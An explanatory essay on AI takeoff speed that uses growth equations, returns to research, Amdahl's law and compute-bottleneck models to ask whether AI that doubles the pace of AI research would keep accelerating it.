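# Takeoff speed: would an AI that doubles the pace of progress soon make it much faster?

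## What it means for AI to double the pace of progress

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that takes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Opinions on takeoff speed differ widely, and much of the disagreement concerns a feedback loop in which AI helps people do AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI helps more. Most people who expect a short takeoff think this loop, once started, will keep accelerating.

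Suppose an AI company, with the help of its own models, makes in one year the progress that used to take it two. The speedup might then compound, bringing four years' worth of progress the next year and eight the year after that. It might hold steady, with every year bringing two years' worth. Or it might fade, because the company has run through the easier ideas sooner and the harder ones need more work than the improved AI can supply. After three years, the company would have made fourteen years of progress at the old rate if the speedup compounded, six if it held steady, and between three and six if it faded.

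The question became practical in November 2026, when the evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

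### What goes into AI progress

An AI company uses four main inputs to make better models. Research labour is the work of having ideas, writing the code to try them and interpreting the results. People used to do all of this work, but AI systems now do some of it. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test those ideas. Training compute is the computing power used to produce the finished model. Data is what the model learns from, such as text, code and problems with known answers.

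Labour and experiment compute together produce software progress, which is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and training methods on the same hardware. Better data counts as software progress because it can improve a model without new chips or changes to the core algorithm. Bostrom's example was a system that learns first from a small database and then from the whole Library of Congress.

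Software progress in turn multiplies the value of training compute. If a new method lets a company get from one month of training what used to take three, the company has in effect tripled its computing power. Researchers therefore track effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained from better software

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the doublings in each add up. A company that doubles both once a year doubles its effective compute twice a year, which is a fourfold gain. Pace here means the number of doublings per year, so a company that gains fourfold every year is progressing at a constant pace. To double its pace, it would have to gain sixteenfold a year. The philosopher David Thorstad stresses the distinction between relative and absolute growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Going from 2 to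 4 is the same relative growth as going from 1 to 2, but twice the absolute gain. When people call progress "exponential", they often mean that it is continuing at its usual pace in this sense.

The pace multiplier is how many times faster overall progress runs than it would without AI's help, or than it did before AI helped. These baselines can give different answers, since a company may also have hired people and bought chips in the meantime. Labour uplift is easy to confuse with the pace multiplier, but it is how many times faster AI makes the researchers' own work, which is only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra warns against picturing a tenfold uplift as every researcher getting a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. A tenfold uplift is closer to every researcher having ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside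 world.

### Three meanings of "twice as fast"

The claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress can mean three very different things: that researchers work twice as fast, that AI software improves twice as fast, or that technology in general advances twice as fast.

Suppose half of a company's AI progress comes from software and half from growing training compute. Suppose also that labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas relationship, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If AI doubles the researchers' speed and nothing else changes, software improves about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Training compute grows at the same rate as before, so the average across the two halves is about 1.2 times the original pace. Researchers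 could therefore truthfully report getting twice as much done while the company's overall progress had sped up by only about a fifth.

If software improves twice as fast, the same company's overall pace rises by half. For its AI to improve twice as fast overall without extra chips, software has to improve three times as fast and the researchers have to work nine times as fast.

Cotra reasons this way from the Anthropic estimate. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it, she estimates that software progress would need to be two to three times faster, and squares that to get a labour uplift of four to nine times. She squares it because she assumes that labour and experiment compute count equally, an assumption she calls very simple. Under that assumption, tripling the rate of software progress takes a ninefold labour uplift, but it would take a 27-fold uplift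 if labour had only a third of the weight, and about a fivefold uplift if it had two thirds.

Cotra adds that a company that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster, and each further gain takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute were enough to offset this. At the doubled pace they no longer are, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the uplift Anthropic needs is already around ten. If a company's AI stopped getting better at research, the doubled pace would fade.

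Doubling the pace of AI software progress affects technology in general less directly. Imagine a drug that takes ten years to reach patients, two for designing the molecule and eight for trials and approval. AI that halves the design time brings the drug out after nine years, a pace multiplier of about 1.1. AI might eventually shorten the trials too, but faster AI software progress doesn't guarantee that. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes the general point that an ability that doesn't help improve itself will grow explosively only to the extent that it rises with one that does. Skill at AI research may well help improve itself, but how much skill at medicine or at building power stations would rise with it has to be assessed separately for each field.

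### From Good's argument to Bostrom's ratio

The idea that the loop would run away dates back to at least 1959, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its lasting form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

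Good's reasoning did not include a timescale. Vinge (1993) argued in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that minds beyond the human level would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials even faster would open a comparable gap over people. Vinge also described a scenario without runaway progress, in which engineers could not automate the design work behind further hardware improvements and performance levelled off, though computers would still be very powerful.

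Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which each system designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which each designs a faster one, and noted that either could happen without the other. For the speed explosion, he quoted an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, had published in 1996 and later withdrew. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs as capable as people do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers noted that physical limits would stop the process well short of infinite speed, but perhaps only after it had gone far beyond the human range.

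Yudkowsky's result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of work. If each doubling instead takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two years. If the work triples each time, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half. The machines speed up in all three cases, but progress speeds up only when the work per doubling stays the same.

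Good left the same thing unproved about intelligence. His argument establishes at most that a machine better than its designers at designing machines could produce something better than they could, not how much better or how soon. For the pace to rise, each improvement must add more to the ability to find the next one than it adds to the difficulty of finding it, and Good gave no reason to think that it would. Chalmers identified a closely related assumption as the most crucial in the argument and named it the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also showed that it could fail, since a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that sequence would design a better one, as Good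 said, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

Bostrom put the same balance into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past a point that Bostrom called crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows as intelligence does. The pace of growth then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If it rises in step with intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If it falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite time. In an example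 that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the book, lists Bostrom's equation as true by definition, so his argument depends on his claims about its two terms. He expected optimisation power to rise, first because human-level AI would attract money and talent and later because the AI would be doing the work, and he thought recalcitrance would probably fall or stay level. The guide expresses doubt about this argument, particularly about how soon crossover would come. In its example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible feedback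 loop. Improving a product makes much difference to its makers only if the product does a large part of their work. Search engines never did, but AI that writes code and runs experiments is a better candidate.

The evidence offered for the proportionality thesis was thin. Chalmers's main example was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single moment from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability cannot be the same thing. The writer Eryk Salvaggio finds a similar gap in present systems in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*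 (2026). Training has made models much better at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but this does not show that they have gained whatever else they would need to improve themselves.

Thorstad is right that one example cannot support a claim about every generation of machines. But he is arguing against growth sustained through many orders of magnitude, and he concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections are therefore stronger against a hundredfold pace than against a fourfold one. How much further acceleration a doubling could produce depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists express this as the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

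## The basic model: when a doubled pace accelerates and when it fades

Most recent work on takeoff speed derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research improves a technology. For AI software it looks like this:

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, which can be read as the amount of useful work an AI system does on a given number of chips. The pace of progress, g, is the growth rate of A, so A doubles at regular intervals while g is constant. R is research input, the amount of research that people and AI systems are doing at the time, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

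The exponent λ (lambda) represents duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling research input would double the pace. Most models put it lower, because researchers working at the same time sometimes chase the same idea or have to wait for each other's results. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assume 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. At that value, doubling research input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes 3.2 times the input.

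The exponent β (beta) represents how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. If β is 0.5, software that is four times better improves at half the pace for the same amount of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy, one-time gains that AI researchers have already made, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

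The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. Suppose research input doubles and then stays at its new level. The pace jumps by a factor of 2^λ, then sinks as the software improves and the remaining ideas get harder. It is back where it started once A has doubled λ/β times. A steady pace therefore needs research input that keeps growing, and r is the number of software doublings that each doubling of input pays for. With r at 1.2, a company whose software doubles every eight months has to double its research input every 9.6 months just to keep going at the same pace. (When input grows exponentially, the running total of research doubles just as often as the input does, so this is the same r as the one that economists define by cumulative effort.)

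The evidence that AI research follows an equation of this form is mostly indirect. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson cite products such as solar panels and transistors, whose cost has fallen by a roughly constant fraction with every doubling of cumulative production. They also cite the economy as a whole, where research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially for decades, though income has grown more slowly. They concede that a different relationship might fit AI better and could overturn their analysis. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

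### A one-off boost

Imagine that AI doubles the output of research once and then gets no better at it. Every researcher has adopted the same coding assistant, say, and the assistant has stopped improving. The equation becomes:

g = 2 × c × R^λ × A^(−β)

At the doubled pace, software that used to double every eight months doubles every four. Cotra's point about easy ideas running out implies that this pace fades. The number of people and chips still grows at the old rate, which is only enough to offset the growing difficulty of research at the old pace, so progress slows back to that pace.

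With λ at 0.6 and r at 1.2, the pace multiplier falls from 2 to 1.5 in about nine months and to 1.1 in a little over three years. If r is 1.5, the multiplier takes about 12 months to fall to 1.5 and four years to fall to 1.1. Although the speedup fades, the company's software ends up 1/β doublings ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For r = 1.2, that is two doublings, or 16 months of progress at the old pace.

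The pace fades faster if the company also stops adding people and chips, because research input is then constant and progress would have slowed even without AI. As Tadepalli notes, a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. In the r = 1.2 example, the boosted company drops below its original human pace within a year, although it is still ahead of what its people could do by then without AI.

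### Full automation on fixed hardware

Now suppose that a company has fully automated its AI research and buys no more chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting R = k × A into the equation, where k is another constant, gives:

g = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of the software now multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β). The pace rises if λ is larger than β, holds steady if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same condition, and warns that the condition overstates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments as well as on thinking.

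Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. The break-even point comes when each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, as with the doublings of computing speed in Yudkowsky's argument. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (r of about 1.7), the number of AI researchers becomes infinite after eight months. If each takes three times as many (r of about 0.6), progress fades.

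Suppose a company's human researchers alone would double its software every eight months, and at the moment of full automation it is doubling every four. With λ at 0.6, the number of months it takes to reach various multiples of the human pace depends on r as follows.

| r | Change in pace with each software doubling | 4 times human pace | 10 times | 100 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
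| 1.5 | +15% | 14 months | 23 months | 28 months | 29 months |
| 1.2 | +7% | 29 months | 46 months | 57 months | 58 months |
| 1.0 | none | never | never | never | never |
| 0.7 | −16% | never (back to human pace after 22 months) | never | never | never |

The arithmetic is easy to check. When r is 1.5, β is 0.4, so the pace grows as A^0.2. Ten times the human pace is five times the starting pace, and A^0.2 reaches 5 when A has grown about 3,100-fold, which takes 11.6 doublings. The first takes 3.7 months (slightly less than four, because the pace is already rising), the next 3.3, the next 2.8, and together they take 23 months. More generally, the pace multiplier after t months is:

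2 ÷ (1 − t/T), where T = 5.77 ÷ (λ − β)

The 5.77 is the four-month doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2. For r = 0.7, T is about −22 months, so the multiplier falls to 1 after about 22 months.

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. For a given r, halving λ doubles every time in the table. In a similar calculation, Chan and colleagues find that the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months if software started out doubling every 4.5 months. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Most models rule this out. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold rise would take about 35 months.

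The starting pace also matters. In the example, full automation begins at only twice the human pace, but replacing every researcher with many fast AI systems could itself cause a large jump in pace. Davidson and Houlden treat this jump separately from r and estimate that it would bring software progress to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. If the company started at eight times the human pace, it would reach ten times in about six weeks with an r of 1.5. Even with an r of 0.7, it would be going at about 2.5 times the human pace after a year, and would take more than three years to slow to the human pace.

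Eth and Davidson's argument has the same two parts. They first argue that soon after full automation, a company could run AI researchers equivalent to millions of top human ones, because the chips that train a model can run a great many copies of it. They guess this might shorten the software doubling time from about six months to one or two. They then ask whether progress would keep accelerating. Their best guess for r, after allowing for fixed hardware, is between about 0.5 and 2, so they consider an explosion "at least decently likely" but are not confident of it. They also point out that software could improve quickly for a while even if progress were slowing. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year.

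### When AI does part of the research

Companies have not yet fully automated their research, so the present situation lies somewhere between a one-off boost and R rising in step with A. The condition for acceleration in the general case is:

r × (percentage rise in R for each 1 per cent rise in A) > 1

A 1 per cent improvement in software makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers the pace of progress by β per cent. It also makes AI more useful for research. If that raises research input by ε per cent, the pace rises by λε per cent. Progress accelerates if λε is greater than β, or equivalently if r × ε is greater than 1, where r = λ/β. For a one-off boost, ε is zero, so no value of r is high enough. For full automation on fixed hardware, ε is 1, so r has to be above 1. If research input rises only half as fast as software improves, r has to be above 2.

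ε could be greater than 1. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might be unable to do the work of one genius. If better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, research input could rise faster than the number of copies. New chips would also increase research input.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break ε down into links that researchers could measure separately. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models produce more research. The strengths of these links multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. They estimate that, for progress to accelerate at present without more people or chips, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the general ability of AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15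 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent, although they think the figure has been rising.

On those numbers, AI was speeding up research by September 2026, when the paper appeared, but not by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The estimate predates METR's study of Anthropic and rests on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it is weak evidence about any one company. But it shows how a company's doubled pace, which would at first fade without more people and chips, could later last without them as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of each link can change, so an acceleration that sustains itself for a while may still run into a bottleneck.

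### Why the pace does not become infinite

When r stays above 1, the model reaches infinite speed on a definite date. In the r = 1.5 example, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before, so, as in Yudkowsky's example, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, here 29 months.

Nobody expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues note that however many researchers there are, they have to solve some problems in sequence, and that chips have a maximum speed. Epoch AI adds a separate parameter to the model for limits on how much research can go on in parallel. There must also be some limit to how good software can get on a given set of chips. By the time software reaches it, r has to fall to zero, because more research could not improve the software further.

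A ceiling could matter long before the pace nears infinity. The table doesn't show how much the software has to improve along the way. Reaching ten times the human pace takes a 3,100-fold improvement if r is 1.5, but a ten-million-fold improvement if r is 1.2. Reaching a hundred times the human pace takes about a 300-million-fold improvement at 1.5 and a 10^17-fold improvement at 1.2. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. The range comes partly from comparing AI training with human learning and partly from listing ways to improve on human learning, and they admit it involves a lot of guesswork. If they are right, a hundredfold pace is out of reach at r = 1.2 unless full automation starts with a much larger jump.

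Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it hits zero at the ceiling. This changes the worked example a lot. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, in the middle of their range, an r that starts at 1.5 drops below 1 about a third of the way there. The pace peaks at about five times the human pace after a little over two years. If r starts at 1.2, the peak is only about two and a half times. These peaks rise in proportion to the initial jump, so a company that started at eight times the human pace instead of twice would peak four times higher. Davidson and Houlden warn that their assumption about how r falls could be too harsh or too generous. Still, an r that starts slightly above 1 far from guarantees a large acceleration.

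### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if every small advance immediately made the AI researchers more productive. In practice, a company must first find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the generation time and argues that it has a decisive effect on how explosive progress can be.

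Ord shows that progress can reach infinity in finite time only if the gains from successive trips round the loop add up without limit while the trips' durations add up to a finite total. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, even a day, only finitely many fit into a year, so progress cannot become infinite however large the gains are. But if each trip takes half as long as the one before, adding the same fixed amount on every trip is enough to reach infinity.

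A minimum generation time rules out infinite speed but still allows growth to keep accelerating. Ord thinks this is the more realistic form of an intelligence explosion. The minimum also slows the earlier stages. With r at 1.5, if the company in the worked example could start using improved software only once every three months, it would take about 36 months instead of 23 to reach ten times the human pace.

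Three months is plausible for a model trained from scratch, since Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can now take that long or more. Eth and Davidson expected training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, the next run could take a third as long and still have ten times the effective compute. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Ord replies that the quickest loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, affect only a small part of what makes it good at research and would probably soon run out of improvements. He expects the slower loops to get much faster but eventually reach a minimum length.

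Ord finds one sequence particularly plausible. The pace rises as AI takes over from people and generation times fall towards the minimum. It then levels off at a much higher rate, with software doubling at regular intervals again, and finally drops as the software nears its ceiling. In that case a doubled pace would grow into a larger multiple and stay there for a time. Ord stresses that even a steady pace could be dangerous at that level, since a tenfold pace would bring ten years of progress every year.

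Ord also shows that we can infer little about where progress will end up from acceleration alone. If an AI system's abilities grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, growth would speed up for ever without the abilities becoming infinite on any date. The eventual outcome depends on how r and the generation time behave at levels of software nobody has reached yet, so current measurements can make an explosion seem more or less likely but cannot confirm it or rule it out. He adds that near the dividing line, small measurement errors can change the forecast completely.

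Whether r is above or below 1 matters much less over a year or two than in the long run. In the worked example, an r of 1.05 eventually leads to infinite speed and an r of 0.95 to a standstill. After two years, though, the pace would be 2.3 times the human pace with the higher r and 1.8 times with the lower.

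## Models of bottlenecks in AI research

The basic model treats research input as one quantity that rises whenever AI improves. Real research needs several things at once: people for the work AI can't do, chips for experiments, chips to run the AI researchers, and time to train the next model. If AI multiplies one of these while the others stay fixed, the pace rises for a while and then levels off. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, traces the gain from AI in any research field to three quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. (This is a different economist from the Charles Jones behind the growth equation.)

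### Work that AI cannot do

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The same formula works for a research project:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes it. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can take over 50 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as people, its half takes five days and the project takes 55, which is 1.8 times as fast. If AI finishes its half instantly, the project still takes 50 days. A company could therefore double its pace this way and then gain nothing more from making AI better at the same tasks.

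The usual reply is that the automated share doesn't stay at half.

| Share of work AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Each halving of the work left to people doubles the maximum speedup. Raising the automated share from 98 to 99 per cent therefore doubles it, as does raising the share from zero to 50, so most of the acceleration could come late. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. If that 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the work people still do.

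Tadepalli estimates how quickly the share of research still done by people could shrink. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. If a company had already automated half its research, people would do 20 per cent of it after one doubling and 8 per cent after two, which would raise the Amdahl limit from 2 to 5 and then to 12. At the rate since 2023, two doublings take less than nine months. But Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software, so two doublings would take about 19 months without more training compute.

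This calculation assumes that tasks are hard for AI because they are long. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days, and that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult. If AI can't do a few short but essential tasks, those tasks will still limit the pace of research even as its time horizon grows.

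The same arithmetic applies to the software that AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that divides its computation between two processes, only one of which AI can help improve. If each process uses half the computation, even eliminating the computation used by the improvable one would only double overall efficiency. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures. They therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress accelerates until the easily improved parts no longer matter much.

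### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI did all the thinking, a company would still have to test its ideas on chips. The Cobb-Douglas relationship used earlier puts no limit on how far extra labour can make up for scarce chips. Economists often use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function, which can include such a limit:

pace of software progress = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

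K is experiment compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at the start. The weight a sets the importance of compute, and ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per unit of labour.

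When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and at zero a company needs them in fixed proportions, as an airline needs pilots and planes. For any σ below 1, holding compute fixed puts a ceiling on the pace, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are. With equal weights, the ceiling and the labour uplift needed to reach various paces are as follows.

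| σ | Highest possible pace | Uplift needed for 2 times the pace | For 4 times | For 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 4.5 | 27 | 810 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 120 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 | only with unlimited labour | impossible | impossible |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates of σ from the wider economy lie between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would put the ceiling at roughly 2 to 100. Epoch AI had based its argument on an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of nearly 6.

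The top three rows barely differ at twice the pace and separate only at higher speeds, where nobody has data. A company that has just doubled its software progress therefore can't tell from the doubling alone whether it could reach ten times the original pace or will stall below six times.

The ceiling also depends on how scarce compute is at the start. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If research spending splits the same way, compute has a weight of two thirds, and the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when σ is 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 when σ is 0.83.

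A company could not stay at its ceiling either, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research input stayed flat. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an intelligence explosion would require if the supply of chips were fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition, r above 1, is enough. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves, and a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help. They consider that fairly implausible.

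### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, which gives 27 yearly observations. For each company and year, they estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of compute and compute use. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can readily replace labour.

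Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of its largest models that a company could afford. Computation got cheaper, but the models grew so much that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

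The two answers differ because they make different assumptions about how better software affects the number of experiments a company can run. Suppose a company's software becomes twice as efficient and its chips stay the same. If it can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, each experiment needs half the compute, so it can run twice as many. But if it uses the gain to train a better frontier model, and has to test ideas on models a thousandth of that size, the test models grow along with the frontier model. Each experiment then takes the same share of the company's chips as before, so the number of experiments doesn't change.

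The data are too poor to settle which case is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training, but they are very far apart. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that such a change could make the second estimate badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio there amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate has a different problem, which is that taking the size of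 frontier models into account changed the answer completely, when it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure.

Forethought's main reply to the compute objection is that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas full automation could raise research labour by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well. In an informal survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Capable researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and learn to extrapolate from smaller models.

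Forethought also notes that over the past decade training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers was also growing quickly and could have made up for some of the drop in experiments.

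Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would not matter much until late in an explosion. Under the formula, it could matter somewhat sooner, because multiplying labour by a thousand makes progress 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only about 10 times as fast if it is 0.83. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

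### Training compute and data

Some software improvements help only models trained with a lot of compute. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers might find excellent methods that their company doesn't have enough chips to use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. A company whose software efficiency was a quarter of that limit could double its efficiency twice before it had to wait for new chips.

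Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The same approach suits AI research because an experiment can show fairly quickly whether a change helped. In biology, feedback is slower and costs more. Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. But it doubts that data shortages would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

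### More capable AI and cheaper AI

AIs that do research also need chips to run on. Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that the basic model treats as one. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If its AI learned to do every research task but needed as much computing power as before, the company would have the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, because the same AI labour would be spread across more tasks. Suppose instead that the AI can do only half the tasks, but becomes so efficient that the chips do the work of 100,000 people. The human researchers can all move to the other half, but if every task is essential, the company still gets only twice as much done as its researchers would alone. To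 get ten times as much done, it needs both improvements, for example AI that can do 90 per cent of the tasks and chips that do the work of 10,000 people.

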